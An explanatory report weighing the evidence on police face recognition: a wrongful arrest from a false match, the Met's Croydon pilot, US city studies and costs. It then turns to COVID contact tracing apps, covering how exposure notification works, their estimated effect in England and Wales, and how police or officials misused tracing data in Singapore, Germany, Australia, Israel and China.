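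An officer showed the manager six photographs, including one of Dillon. She wrote that she was "100% percent sure" Dillon was the man. More than two months had passed since that night, when she had been too busy to see or hear everything the man did. The police never showed the photographs to the girl. The complaint alleges that they also never asked McDonald's for older footage of the regular customer or for its mobile-order or payment records, although the man appeared to have ordered in advance.

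The investigation then stopped for six months. On 31 July the investigator applied for an arrest warrant, citing the 93 per cent match and the manager's identification. The application left out the number-plate search, the fact that the suspect was a regular, where Dillon lived, his denial, his scar and the poor quality of the picture. A judge signed the warrant the next day.

A sheriff's deputy arrested Dillon at home in front of his wife on 26 August 2024. He spent the night in custody, then borrowed money and pledged the title to his truck to get out. He could not work for about a month and fell behind on his rent. Prosecutors dropped the charges on 24 October, but clearing the arrest from his record took almost a year, and his mugshot stayed on third-party websites.

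The Jacksonville Beach police already had a rule that a match was strictly an investigative lead and that officers must make their own identification. The rule did not say what counted as an identification, and an officer could easily think that a photo lineup was enough. T.K. Waters, the Jacksonville sheriff, said that if anyone came to him with only a face recognition match as grounds for an arrest, he would probably throw them out of his office. The police in this case had a witness as well as a match, but the witness had, in effect, repeated the match.

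The evidence that could have cleared Dillon was easy to obtain, and the investigator already had much of it. More accurate software would make such cases rarer, but the police would also have avoided this one by giving the judge all the facts they had.

### Fifteen known wrongful arrests

As of June 2026, the ACLU of Florida had counted 15 publicly known wrongful arrests in the United States after false face recognition matches. More than half involved a witness who picked the wrong person from a photo lineup. Some of the arrests were far worse than Dillon's. For example, the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office had Jalil Richardson brought from North Carolina over a car theft and held him for nearly three months before prosecutors dropped the charges.

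The true number is almost certainly higher. Maryland police had Kimberlee Williams arrested in June 2021, but her case became public only in April 2026. Christopher Gatlin's arrest in St Louis took more than three years to become public. Other arrests from the same years may still be unknown, because cases usually become public when somebody sues or talks to a reporter, and a defendant may never learn that the police used the software. Willie Lynch, whom Jacksonville police arrested in 2015 over a $50 drug sale, knew they had used it and says the match was false, but he could not get the records he needed to challenge it.

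The rate is even harder to estimate, because it depends on how many arrests followed a search as well as how many of those were wrong. Police run more than 8,000 searches a month on FACES alone, so 15 cases nationwide over several years would be a tiny share of searches. But most searches probably don't lead to an arrest, and the ACLU believes that the sheriff's office that runs FACES doesn't audit its accuracy.

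Britain has a similar gap. Police ran more than half a million searches of the national database between 2018 and 2024, and by November 2025 forces had told the chiefs' council of no wrongful arrests resulting from them. Nobody knows how many innocent people officers questioned because of a match. The inspectors' findings a year later suggest that some forces might not recognise a wrongful arrest caused by a false match.

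## Whether police face recognition reduces crime

When police say that face recognition works, they may mean that it leads to arrests, that it catches people who would otherwise have stayed free, or that it reduces crime. Arrests are easy to count, but it is much harder to show that officers would not have made them without face recognition, and harder still to show that it reduced crime.

### Whom the cameras catch

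The Metropolitan Police made 962 arrests using live face recognition in the year to September 2025, over 203 deployments. According to *LFR helping to make the capital safer, according to new report* (Jacques, 2025), 549 of those arrested were wanted by the courts, 347 were wanted by the Met, and 85 had breached court conditions, such as those imposed on some sex offenders and stalkers. These figures add up to 981, presumably because some people belong in two categories. More than a quarter of the arrests concerned violence against women and girls. The force made more than 2,000 arrests with the cameras between the start of 2024 and June 2026, according to its announcement *Met Commissioner to announce plans to introduce LFR into crime hotspots* (2026).

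In *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London* (2026), Zoë Garbett uses the Met's own figures to argue that the cameras mostly catch less serious offenders. Garbett, a Green Party member of the London Assembly, wants the force to stop using them. Theft and related offences were the most common reason for arrest, followed by breaches of court orders and similar conditions. The Met's annual report listed no arrests for terrorism, and officers told Garbett in 2026 that there were no missing people on the watchlists.

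In 2025 officers also stopped 925 people without taking further action, compared with 1,130 they arrested. Most of these stops were probably not mistakes, because watchlists include people whom police want to check, such as registered sex offenders. The force says in *Arrest landmark for Met officers using live facial recognition* that it has found a breach of conditions 21 per cent of the time, so the rest of the time officers presumably stopped somebody who was obeying the rules.

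### Whether police would have found them anyway

The Met's claim that these people might otherwise have stayed free is clearly true of some of them. At the 2025 Notting Hill Carnival, the cameras identified a man wanted by the courts for nearly ten years for harassing a woman. In Croydon they identified a 36-year-old woman who had failed to appear in court over an assault in 2004. But Garbett points out that she was probably about 15 at the time of the assault, and arresting her two decades later may have prevented very little crime.

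The Croydon cameras also led to the arrest of a man wanted for a rape there a few months earlier. Arresting him may well have protected people, but detectives would have been looking for him anyway. So the arrests that most clearly depend on the cameras are not always the ones that prevent the most harm.

In January 2025 a face recognition alert in London led officers to stop David Cheneler, a 73-year-old registered sex offender, who was with a six-year-old girl in breach of a court order. He was later sentenced to two years in prison. Police could have visited him at home many times without discovering the breach.

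Individual cases cannot show how often the cameras change the outcome. The Met has said that fixed cameras in Croydon found wanted people 50 per cent faster than its vans did, but the figure compares two ways of using face recognition. To show what face recognition adds, the force would have to compare it with ordinary police work.

### The Croydon pilot

From October 2025 to March 2026, the Met mounted cameras on lampposts and other street furniture at both ends of Croydon's high street. More than 470,000 people walked past during 24 operations, and officers made 173 arrests, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* (2026). Recorded crime in the area was 10.5 per cent lower than in the same months a year earlier, and offences involving violence against women and girls were 21 per cent lower. Sir Mark Rowley, the head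 of the force, cited these results in June when announcing plans for fixed cameras in Soho and the rest of the West End.

Comparing the same months removes the effect of the seasons, but other things can change from one winter to the next. Crime may have been falling across London. Police chose Croydon partly because it was a crime hotspot, and places chosen after an unusually bad period tend to improve even if nobody intervenes (regression to the mean). The operations also brought extra officers to the high street, and officers can deter crime without cameras.

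The Met had already used face recognition vans in Croydon in the previous year, so the 10.5 per cent figure compares fixed cameras with occasional vans. More than half of the 249 face recognition arrests there between the start of 2024 and January 2026 seem to have come from outside the pilot.

A control area would deal with the first of these problems. If crime in similar London town centres had fallen by 8 per cent over the same months, the best estimate of the pilot's effect would be a fall of about 2.5 percentage points. If crime there had risen by 3 per cent, the best estimate would be a fall of about 13.5 points. The Met's announcement gives no figure for anywhere else in London, so nobody can make this comparison from it.

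Serious violence, at least, appears to have been falling across London. Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop* reports that the city had 97 murders in 2025, its lowest rate per person on record. Murders are too rare to reveal much about the trend in theft or assault, but crime in Croydon may simply have been falling along with crime everywhere else in the city. Rowley gives face recognition some of the credit for the murder figure too, but that claim has the same weakness as the one about Croydon, since he also credits better detective work and action against organised crime.

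The cameras were also off for most of the pilot. At one arrest every 35 minutes of use, the 173 arrests would have taken about 100 of the pilot's roughly 4,400 hours. If the cameras cut crime by a tenth, nearly all of that reduction must have happened while they were off.

The Spectator Australia argues that the fall in crime probably reflects deterrence, because people offend less when they expect to be caught. This is possible, and it would help that passers-by cannot easily tell whether a fixed camera is on. But a shoplifter who is not on the watchlist runs no extra risk of arrest. Wanted people have a better reason to avoid the high street, though they may then commit crimes somewhere else.

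The arrests themselves might also have reduced crime by taking a few prolific offenders off the street. The Met says that 61 per cent of the offences linked to the arrests took place in Croydon, which makes this more plausible. The size of any effect depends on how many of the 173 people stayed in custody and for how long.

### What researchers found in Essex

University of Cambridge researchers studied whether live face recognition reduced crime in Essex between January and June 2025. According to the campaign group Big Brother Watch, they found no noticeable effect on crime during or after deployments. A campaign group's account needs some caution, but Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition: Algorithm Performance, Testing and Threshold Setting* (2026), which summarises the Cambridge work, doesn't claim that crime fell either, though it discusses accuracy at length and mentions more than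 120 arrests.

Occasional deployments over six months would reveal only a large effect, so the result does not rule out a modest one. The Essex system may also have been a poor test of the technology. When the Cambridge researchers sent actors on the watchlist past the cameras, the software recognised only 50.7 per cent of them at the force's usual threshold, Biometric Update reported. The National Physical Laboratory's figure for the same supplier's software was 89 per cent. If the Cambridge figure is closer to performance on the street, the system missed about half of the wanted people who passed the cameras.

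### The study of 268 American cities

The best evidence that face recognition reduces crime comes from the United States, where police mostly use retrospective searches. These could deter a wider range of people than live cameras do, because they are not limited to a watchlist. *Police facial recognition applications and violent crime control in U.S. cities* followed 268 cities from 1997 to 2020 and used differences in when they adopted the technology to estimate its effect.

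The method, called difference-in-differences, compares changes in crime. Suppose the homicide rate falls from 10 to 8 per 100,000 people in a city that adopts face recognition, and from 12 to 11 in a city that does not. The first city improved by 2 and the second by 1, so the method attributes the remaining 1 to face recognition. With many cities and years, researchers estimate the effect with a regression, which in its simplest form is

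*Y*(*c*, *t*) = *a*(*c*) + *b*(*t*) + *βD*(*c*, *t*) + error.

Here *Y* is the crime rate in city *c* in year *t*. *a* accounts for whatever makes a city permanently more or less violent, and *b* accounts for changes that affect all cities in a given year. *D* is 1 if the city has adopted face recognition and 0 otherwise, so *β* is the estimated effect. The estimate is right only if crime in the adopting cities would have followed the same trend as in the others without face recognition.

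The study found that face recognition reduced rates of homicide and felony violence without increasing racial disparities in arrests for violent offences. Cities that adopted it earlier saw larger reductions. The researchers report that their checks for similar crime trends before adoption support their conclusions. The study is much better evidence than the Croydon figures because it has a comparison group and covers many years.

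The estimate could still be wrong if cities adopt face recognition when crime is unusually high. Dave (2022), in *U.S. cities are backing off banning facial recognition as crime rises*, reported that New Orleans was about to reconsider its ban after a 67 per cent rise in homicide reports. That was after the study period, but if earlier adopters acted for similar reasons, some of the later fall in their crime rates may be regression to the mean. Cities may also adopt other policing tools at the same time. New York and Los Angeles, for example, combine face recognition with street cameras and number-plate readers, and the study's regression cannot easily separate the effects of tools adopted together.

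The result for early adopters is also odd, because cities that adopted face recognition in the early years of the study got far less accurate software than police have now. The researchers take the result as a sign that the benefits grow over time, and police may have learned to use the software better and bought newer versions. But perhaps those cities were improving faster for other reasons.

If the benefits do grow, the simple regression has a different problem, because it partly compares later adopters with earlier ones. Suppose face recognition cuts homicide by one more point in each year of use. When a second city adopts it, homicide falls by one point there in the first year, but it also falls by another point in the city that adopted earlier, so comparing the two shows no effect. Unless the researchers corrected for this bias, it would make the technology look less effective than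 it is.

The estimated effect of a policy can depend on the method used. *Heterogeneous causal effects of neighborhood policing in New York City* (2020) compared several methods on the same police data for another policy introduced in stages. Difference-in-differences showed a moderate fall in violent crime, but a synthetic control, which compares each police precinct with a weighted mixture of others that had similar crime rates beforehand, showed no fall.

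Adoption is also a poor measure of use. Detroit has had face recognition since 2017, but its police used it only nine times in 2025, according to Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police*. A regression that records only whether a city has the technology would treat Detroit the same as a city that runs thousands of searches.

### Two student theses

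*Facing the Facts* (Taliaferro, 2025), an undergraduate thesis at the University of Virginia, avoids some of these problems by studying bans, which have clear dates. Eight Massachusetts municipalities banned face recognition between June 2019 and December 2021. If the technology reduces crime, crime should have risen there compared with similar places. Taliaferro mostly found no statistically significant change, though property damage went up and vehicle theft went down.

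In a thesis on Chicago, Gao found less vehicle theft after police began using face recognition in 2013, and no link with homicide, robbery or assault. The two theses therefore report opposite results for vehicle theft. Testing many types of crime is likely to produce a few significant results by chance, and these look like examples. Neither thesis reproduces the 268-city study's result, but neither is strong enough to overturn it, because the Massachusetts bans covered few places and coincided with the pandemic, and Chicago is a single city.

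There is little evidence to add from outside Britain and the United States. Taliaferro cites a study of face recognition by Beraja and colleagues, but they measured political unrest rather than crime.

### Racial disparities in arrests

Johnson, Johnson and colleagues, who also produced the 268-city study, reached a less favourable conclusion about race in an earlier paper. *Facial recognition systems in policing and racial disparities in arrests* (2022) compared 1,136 cities and found larger disparities between Black and white arrest rates where police used face recognition. The researchers matched cities by their estimated likelihood of adopting the technology, so that cities with and without it would be similar in other ways.

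The later study has the better design because it follows the same cities over time. In a comparison at one moment, a disparity that existed before the software arrived can look like one that the software caused. But the later study covers only arrests for violent offences. Officers have more discretion over minor offences, and face recognition could widen disparities there without affecting arrests for violence. The 2022 paper recommends policies that guide and sometimes restrict this discretion, and the later result does not make those policies unnecessary.

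### What an arrest costs

Even if face recognition reduces crime, the same money and officers might reduce it more if police used them differently. The Met says its cameras boost productivity, but it does not record how many officer hours a deployment takes. Garbett was told that the force had never submitted a business case. Essex Police (2025) said that working out the cost of each deployment would require a manual review.

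In 2023 the Met put its spending on software and equipment at £500,000, which is less than £250 for each arrest it has made since the start of 2024. That figure excludes later purchases and wages. Police in South Wales spent more than £3.5 million on face recognition from 2017 to 2024 and made 93 arrests, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition cost, false alerts for Wales police falling over time*. This is about £38,000 an arrest, but much of the spending was early investment, and the annual total had fallen to £188,000 by 2024.

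Officers' time may matter more than equipment. At Croydon's rate of one arrest every 35 minutes, a team of 20 would spend nearly 12 officer-hours on each arrest, before any paperwork. That time could be well spent on a rapist whom detectives have sought for months, but poorly spent on someone whose address they already have.

Police could also send the same officers on ordinary foot patrols. The University of Cambridge (2021) reported on randomised trials of patrols in crime hotspots in Essex and Bedfordshire. In Bedfordshire, the severity of crime fell by more than 99 per cent by the fourth consecutive day of patrols, with no clear increase nearby. Severity scores give serious crimes more weight, so a handful of them can change the result a lot. Other results are less impressive. The UK government's *Hot spot policing in England and Wales, year ending March 2023* evaluated patrols in places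 with a lot of serious violence and generally found no significant effect on other types of crime.

### A trial that could settle the question

The patrol trials show that police can test their methods properly. For face recognition, they could randomly assign crime hotspots to three groups. The first would get cameras and the officers who usually accompany them, the second would get the same number of officers for the same hours without cameras, and the third would get normal policing. Comparing crime in the first two groups would show what the cameras contributed. Researchers should also count crime in neighbouring streets, in case offenders move there. They should count emergency calls as well as recorded crimes, because extra officers may record offences that nobody would otherwise have reported.

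The trial would have to be fairly large. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 10 per cent fall in crime at the usual 5 per cent significance level, researchers would need about 1,500 crimes in each of the two groups. To detect a 5 per cent fall, they would need about 6,000 in each. These figures assume that crimes happen independently and that hotspots are otherwise alike, so a real trial would need more.

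Police could use a similar lottery to find out whether they would have caught people without face recognition. They would randomly leave some lower-risk wanted people off the watchlists for six months, then compare how many of those left off and those kept on they had arrested by any means. Suspects who might be dangerous would always stay on the list, so the trial would not show how much the cameras help to catch dangerous suspects.

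The Met plans to move its West End cameras as crime patterns change, and to expand across London from 2027. If it chose some locations at random, it could run much of this trial as part of the rollout.

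## What contact tracing achieved and what became of its data

The evidence is better for contact tracing apps than for police cameras, because researchers could compare neighbouring places where uptake of the apps differed widely. The most thorough estimates suggest that the app for England and Wales prevented hundreds of thousands of infections in its first three months, even though it kept records of people's contacts on their own phones. Other countries stored tracing data on servers, and police in several of them obtained it.

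### How exposure notification works

Google and Apple announced their exposure notification system on 10 April 2020 and built it into Android phones and iPhones. Health authorities then wrote apps that used it. According to Kendall (2026), a statistician who helped evaluate the British app, over 80 countries adopted the system.

Each day the phone picks a new random number, the daily key, and keeps it secret. It uses this key to compute an identifier, which it replaces roughly every 15 minutes. In simplified form, the identifier is E(*K*, *t*), where *K* is the daily key, *t* is the number of the current ten-minute interval and E is an encryption function. Anyone who has the key can recompute all 144 possible identifiers for that day. To anyone else they look like unrelated random numbers, so a shop that recorded two of them could not tell whether they came from the same phone.

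The phone broadcasts its current identifier over Bluetooth several times a second. Every few minutes it scans for other phones' identifiers and stores them for 14 days with the time and strength of each signal.

When someone tests positive, the app asks whether they want to warn their contacts. Health authorities normally require a code or a confirmed test result first, to stop pranksters from reporting false infections. If the user agrees, the phone uploads its own daily keys for the days when the user may have been infectious, but not the identifiers it received from other phones. The server publishes the keys, and every other phone downloads them, recomputes the identifiers and checks for matches among those it has recorded. For 10,000 infected people with ten keys each, a phone has to download about 1.6 megabytes and check 14.4 million identifiers, which is easy for modern hardware.

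A match shows only that two phones were within Bluetooth range. To estimate how close they were, the phone compares the strength at which the other phone transmitted with the strength of the signal that arrived. It then computes a risk score, roughly

score = infectiousness × sum of (minutes of contact × weight for closeness).

Ten minutes at full weight and 20 minutes at half weight, for example, count as 20 minutes. If the total passes a threshold set by the health authority, the phone warns its owner. The estimate of distance is rough, because a body or a bag between two phones also weakens the signal.

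British officials set the app's threshold at 15 minutes within two metres, to match the rule human contact tracers used. Christophe Fraser, the Oxford epidemiologist whose team proposed the app to the government, thinks they missed a chance to test and improve that rule. He adds in *Witness Statement of Professor Christophe Fraser* (2025) that engineers had found a way to detect whether a contact was indoors, where the virus spreads more easily, but that privacy considerations ruled it out.

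### What each design reveals

In a centralised system, an infected user's phone uploads the identifiers it has heard, so the two designs expose people to different observers.

| Observer | Exposure notification | Centralised system |
|---|---|---|
| Health authority | Gets the daily keys of infected users who agree to share them, but not their contacts | Can see whom infected users met, and in Singapore and Australia could look up their phone numbers |
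| Another user | Can sometimes work out who was infected, especially with software that logs when it heard each identifier | Can work this out mainly after meeting very few people |
| Someone with Bluetooth receivers around a city | Can link an infected person's identifiers for a whole day once the server publishes the key | Cannot link them without the server's secrets, but with those could follow every user |
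| Police or a thief with access to the server | Get keys that are already public | Get records of who met whom |

Exposure notification therefore protects everyone from the state, but gives infected people slightly less protection from technically skilled neighbours. For most people this is a good trade, since few neighbours will put up Bluetooth receivers, while any police force can send a server's owner a legal demand. In both designs, an attacker can cause false warnings by recording identifiers outside a testing centre and rebroadcasting them in a school. Exposure notification limits this by rejecting identifiers more than about two hours out of date. Implementation mistakes can also expose identifiers. In 2021 researchers discovered that Android phones were copying them into a system log that some pre-installed apps could read, and Google had to issue a fix.

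Britain tried both designs, starting with a centralised app that the health service piloted on the Isle of Wight in May 2020. People there downloaded it more than 54,000 times, equivalent to 38 per cent of the island's population. The main scientific argument for central storage was that records of who met whom might help officials understand superspreading. But Fraser says that, as far as he knows, nobody on the app team ever had access to the pilot data. His group had already advised the government that public trust and uptake mattered more than the extra information.

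On 15 June 2020 officials recommended switching to the Google and Apple system, according to a statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025). Fraser lists privacy among the likely reasons, along with trouble measuring distance and the app's unreliability on iPhones, which were about half of the country's smartphones. Apple limited what apps could do with Bluetooth in the background unless they used its own system, so a government that wanted a centralised app had to accept one that worked badly. Apple and Google still had this power in April 2021, when they blocked an update to the British app that would have let infected users upload the list of venues they had visited. This protected users, but it meant that two American companies were enforcing a privacy rule on an elected government, and British voters could not have removed them if they had chosen a worse rule.

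### Why uptake counts twice

Both people in a contact need the app, so if a share *u* of the population uses it and people mix at random, it covers about *u*² of contacts. Towards the end of 2020, researchers put uptake in England and Wales at 28 per cent, which would cover about 8 per cent of contacts. Over the first year, uptake averaged 15.8 per cent in the tenth of local areas that used the app least and 35.3 per cent in the tenth that used it most, which would cover about 2.5 and 12.5 per cent of contacts respectively.

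People do not mix at random, which raises the share of contacts the app covers. If half the population had 46 per cent uptake, the other half had 10 per cent, and the halves never met, average uptake would still be 28 per cent but the app would cover 11 per cent of contacts. But after an update in December 2020 fixed a counting fault, the number of active users settled at 13.5 million, or 23 per cent of the population, and only 71 to 88 per cent of users had Bluetooth tracing switched on. With those figures, the square rule gives coverage of only about 3 per cent, before allowing for infected users who chose not to send warnings.

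An app that reaches so few contacts can still prevent many infections, because its effect compounds. If it cuts transmission by 2 per cent, each infected person infects 2 per cent fewer people, who in turn infect 2 per cent fewer, so after *n* rounds of infection new cases are 0.98^*n* times what they would have been. If cases would otherwise have held steady, the total over 15 rounds, or about 12 weeks, is 15 per cent lower.

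### Cases averted in England and Wales

*The epidemiological impact of the NHS COVID-19 App* (Wymant, Ferretti and colleagues, 2021) estimated the app's effect from October to December 2020 in two ways. *Epidemiological impacts of the NHS COVID-19 app in England and Wales* (Kendall, Tsallis and colleagues, 2023) extended one of those methods to the app's first year.

| Period and method | Cases averted (range) | Deaths averted (range) |
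|---|---|---|
| October–December 2020, model | 284,000 (108,000–450,000) | 4,200 (1,600–6,600) |
| October–December 2020, comparison of neighbouring areas | 594,000 (317,000–914,000) | 8,700 (4,700–13,500) |
| First year, model | 1 million (450,000–1.4 million) | 9,600 (4,600–13,000) |

England and Wales recorded 1.9 million cases in the first three months, so the two estimates for that period mean that the app cut cases by about 13 or 24 per cent.

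The app sent about 1.7 million warnings in those months, and roughly 6 per cent of recipients later reported a positive test, which makes about 102,000 infected people. Wymant and colleagues modelled how many infections those people avoided causing by staying at home, and how many further infections would have followed. Their estimate of 284,000 averted cases works out at nearly three per infected person. That is plausible in a growing epidemic, but it depends heavily on whether people followed the quarantine rules. In one set of surveys only 11 per cent of people in quarantine said they had followed them properly, while other surveys found adherence above 80 per cent. The researchers assumed that quarantine prevented 61 per cent of the transmission it could have prevented.

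The comparison of neighbouring local authorities needs no assumption about obedience. Each extra percentage point of app uptake went with about 2.3 per cent fewer cases. But app users may have been more careful people in richer, more rural places. Wymant and colleagues checked this by looking at case numbers from before the app existed, and found that later uptake was associated with those too, which the app cannot have caused. That association disappeared when they compared only neighbours that had started with similar case numbers. Careful places may still have become more careful that autumn, in which case the higher estimate includes the effect of their added caution.

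A change to the app at the end of October 2020 provides further evidence. Its developers lowered the risk threshold, and warnings per infected user nearly tripled. In the comparison of neighbours, the reduction in cases for each extra percentage point of uptake then rose from 1.1 to 2.9 per cent. Careful people are unlikely to have become so much more careful just when the software changed. However, the 1.1 per cent estimate was very imprecise, with an interval that almost reached zero. The model's estimate rose by a similar factor, but this is not additional evidence, because the model multiplies by the number of warnings.

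The first-year estimate is weaker. Kendall and colleagues could not repeat the comparison of neighbours, because people moved around more from the spring of 2021 and had different levels of immunity. The range of their estimate mainly reflects uncertainty about how far people cut their contacts after a warning. They also assume that the government would have imposed the same restrictions without the app. Using a model, they estimate that the app averted 9,600 deaths in a year. This is barely more than the comparison of neighbours gives for the first three months alone, so the choice of method changes the estimate about as much as nine extra months of use.

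Most of these researchers had advised on the app or helped to run it. Fraser argues that only a team working closely with its changing data system could have evaluated the app properly, and that peer review supplied the independent check. *Impact of NHS COVID 19 app* (Kendall, 2021) acknowledges that the privacy design also left the researchers short of data, but they still learned a surprising amount from what they had. Later work on seven million anonymous contacts showed that households accounted for about 6 per cent of contacts but 40 per cent of transmissions. It also showed that the typical exposure that led to infection lasted six hours, which makes the 15-minute rule look crude.

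The app also asked many uninfected people to quarantine. It sent seven million warnings in its first year, about seven for each case averted and 730 for each death averted, and most people who received one never reported a positive test. This was no worse than manual tracing, where 6.9 per cent of close contacts tested positive in the winter of 2020–21. But quarantine is a heavy burden, and Fraser calls it the most harmful part of the tracing programme. He thinks it stopped being proportionate in the spring of 2021, when daily rapid tests could have replaced it. The government kept it until August, and the app sent so many warnings that summer that newspapers wrote of a "pingdemic". The number of phones with tracing switched on fell from 13.9 million in June to 10.6 million in September.

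### Seventeen contacts in New South Wales

Australia launched a centralised app, COVIDSafe, in April 2020. Researchers in New South Wales compared it with human tracers over the following six months, when the state had 619 relevant cases with more than 25,000 close contacts. The app found 17 contacts whom the tracers had missed, less than 0.1 per cent of the total.

COVIDSafe often failed to detect phones, especially locked iPhones, and only about a fifth of the infected people used it. There were also so few cases that the state's tracers could interview everyone at length, which left the app little to find. In England and Wales, by contrast, manual tracers reached 1.8 contacts per case in late 2020 and the app reached 4.4. The Australian result is therefore weak evidence of what an app can do in a large outbreak, but it does show that an app adds almost nothing where human tracers are already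 keeping up. The government had spent about A$21 million on COVIDSafe by the time it closed the app in August 2022, and the health minister said the app had found only two infected people whom tracers had not.

Few other countries have even this much evidence. Fraser reports that most governments either did not evaluate their apps or published too little detail for anyone to judge them, partly because the apps were designed to put privacy first. In 2022 a Council of Europe resolution called for proper evaluation of digital health tools.

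### What the British inquiry found

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Test, trace and isolate (Module 7) Report*, published on 19 November 2026, covers the whole tracing system, of which the app was a small part. According to Hits Radio's *UK Covid Inquiry*, the report found that the country was badly unprepared, that people asked to isolate received too little money and practical help, and that digitally excluded groups had trouble using the apps. It makes nine recommendations, including better data collection, and calls for a single UK-wide system with reliable financial support.

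The finding about support matters for the estimates above because a warning prevents infections only if its recipient can afford to stay at home. Richard Machin, an academic expert on the scheme meant to compensate people for isolating, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) that the app could not always refer them to it. Such failures are easy to miss when the debate is about privacy and case numbers, so the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Answers in the App Store* (2023) assessed tracing apps on inequality, public legitimacy and governance as well as effectiveness.

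The inquiry may also revive the argument about central records. ADPH (2026), the association of Britain's local public health directors, welcomed the report and asked for the health service and local councils to routinely share detailed data, down to postcode level. Local teams struggled without such data in 2020. But records that many offices routinely share are also the easiest for officials to use for other purposes.

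### Singapore's broken assurance

Singapore's TraceTogether was one of the first Bluetooth tracing apps. Its server could link identifiers to phone numbers, and users who tested positive had to hand over their contact records. In June 2020 Vivian Balakrishnan, the minister in charge, said the data would be used only for contact tracing. By the end of the year, about 78 per cent of residents had the app or a small token that did the same job, a far higher share than in Britain.

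In January 2021 another minister told Parliament that the police could obtain TraceTogether data under the ordinary criminal procedure code, which lets them demand any information relevant to an investigation. Balakrishnan said he had not thought of that law when he gave the assurance. The police had already used the power in a murder inquiry, but apparently learned nothing because the suspect did not have the app.

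The news caused public anger that was unusual for Singapore, and some people asked the government to delete their data. Parliament responded within a month by passing a law that allowed police to use the data only when investigating seven categories of serious crime, including murder, rape and terrorism, and made other misuse an offence. The law was still weaker than the original promise. The government shut the system down in 2023 and said it had deleted the data, except for the records from the murder case, which it would keep indefinitely.

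The minister's assurance failed in Singapore because an existing law overrode it and the server held data useful to the police. If the country had used exposure notification, the police could have used the same power to get only a list of random keys.

### Check-ins in Germany and Western Australia

Germany had a privacy-protecting Bluetooth app, but many of its states also paid for Luca, a private app that people used to check in to bars and restaurants. Luca stored encrypted names and phone numbers on a server, and decrypting them required both the venue and the local health office. Federal law also allowed such records to be used only for tracing infections.

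Neither safeguard kept guest data from the police in Mainz. A man suffered a fatal fall after leaving a pub there in November 2021, and the police wanted to find witnesses. The health office asked the pub to release its guest data as though there had been an infection, and the police contacted 21 people from the list. The encryption worked as designed, but the two parties who could unlock the data both cooperated, one of them probably without knowing the real reason. When journalists reported the case in January 2022, prosecutors admitted that they had lacked a legal basis and apologised. Although the statute had not prevented the search, it made clear that the search was wrong. Politicians and privacy advocates urged people to delete Luca, and over the following months the states let their contracts lapse.

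Australia had two tracing systems under different laws, which makes it a closer test of what a statute can do. In May 2020 the federal parliament made it a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, to use COVIDSafe data for almost any purpose except contact tracing. The act overrode other laws, including police powers, and made it illegal to require anyone to install the app. Intelligence agencies collected some COVIDSafe data while intercepting other communications, but their inspector-general found no evidence that they had decrypted or used it.

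The act did not cover the states' check-in apps. Police in Western Australia obtained records from one of these, SafeWA, in a murder investigation, although the government had told people that the records were for contact tracing. The state government asked the police to stop, but they declined because the law allowed it, and in June 2021 the state parliament had to ban the practice. The comparison is imperfect, because a list of people at a venue is more useful to detectives than a list of Bluetooth contacts. But it suggests that legislators should ban police use of the data before anyone signs up, and that the ban should cover every system that collects the same kind of data.

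### Israel's security service and the Supreme Court

In March 2020 the Israeli government used emergency regulations to let the Shin Bet, the domestic security service, trace contacts by searching phone records that it already collected to fight terrorism. The repurposing went the other way in Singapore and Germany, where police used health data for surveillance.

Israel's Supreme Court ruled in April 2020 that such a serious intrusion could not continue under emergency regulations and needed legislation. The Knesset, the country's parliament, passed a law in July. In March 2021 the court told the government to limit the tracking to infected people who would not cooperate with human tracers. The government revived broader tracking that November, when the Omicron variant appeared, but dropped it within days.

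The tracking was also inaccurate. Israel's State Comptroller reported in 2020 that about 3.5 per cent of the people the Shin Bet identified were infected, compared with 24 per cent of those human tracers identified. Because phone-mast records are coarse, the service quarantined many people who had been on a different floor or in a passing car.

The court was decisive in this case, but slow. Tracking went on for most of a year between its two main rulings because a Knesset majority passed the law the court had asked for. The rulings also covered only the use of phone records against the virus, and the security service kept its database.

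### Norway suspends its app

Norway's first app, Smittestopp, collected GPS locations as well as Bluetooth contacts and sent both to a central server. On 12 June 2020, two months after the launch, the country's data protection authority gave notice that it intended to ban the app from processing personal data. It argued that infections were low and few people were using the app, so the benefit was too small to justify recording users' movements. The Norwegian Institute of Public Health disagreed, but suspended the app three days later and deleted the data.

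The regulator applied the proportionality test while it could still prevent harm, before any scandal had occurred or any police officer had asked for data. It had the power to stop the system, and it judged that the system achieved too little to justify the intrusion. In December the institute launched a replacement that used exposure notification and collected no location data.

### Red codes for bank depositors in Henan

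China used health codes to restrict movement as well as to warn people. Local governments gave each resident a green, yellow or red code on a phone, and people had to show a green one to board a train or enter most buildings. A red code usually meant quarantine.

In April 2022 several small banks in Henan province froze customers' deposits. When depositors travelled to the provincial capital, Zhengzhou, in June to demand their money, many found that their health codes had turned red although they had recently tested negative. Companions who had no money in the banks kept their green codes. Some depositors who had stayed at home also received red codes after scanning a Zhengzhou check-in code shared online.

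The story spread quickly on Chinese social media, and even some state media commentators condemned the misuse. An official investigation found that local officials had given red codes to 1,317 depositors, and the city punished five of those responsible. Because no court or independent regulator had supervised the codes, public anger was the only safeguard that worked, and only after the codes had been misused. The depositors were able to protest again in July, when unidentified men in plain clothes beat them.

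The officials in Singapore and Mainz wanted information from a tracing system, while those in Zhengzhou wanted to use one to stop people from moving. Deleting old records or keeping contacts on phones would not have prevented the misuse in Zhengzhou. A government can misuse any pass that people need for daily life if it can cancel the pass without giving a reason.

### What happened when the apps closed

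Many governments shut their systems down. The app for England and Wales closed in April 2023, and Germany stopped sending warnings through its Bluetooth app at the end of the same month. Neither government had a central list of contacts to delete, and the phones had always erased identifiers after 14 days. Britain never passed a law for its app, although Parliament's human rights committee drafted one in 2020 and urged ministers to adopt it. The design of exposure notification provided most of the protection that such a law would have given.

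The British app sent some data to a server, including users' postcode districts and counts of warnings. UKHSA's *NHS COVID-19 app privacy notice* names the Department of Health and Social Care as the body legally responsible for users' personal data. In 2023 UKHSA still offered researchers the anonymised statistics on request, so outsiders could check the estimates of cases averted.

Switzerland combined a decentralised app with a statute, passed in June 2020, that made using the app voluntary, banned anyone from treating people worse for not using it, and required the government to shut it down once it was no longer needed. The government switched it off in April 2022. Australia's act likewise required officials to delete the central store of COVIDSafe data when the app closed.

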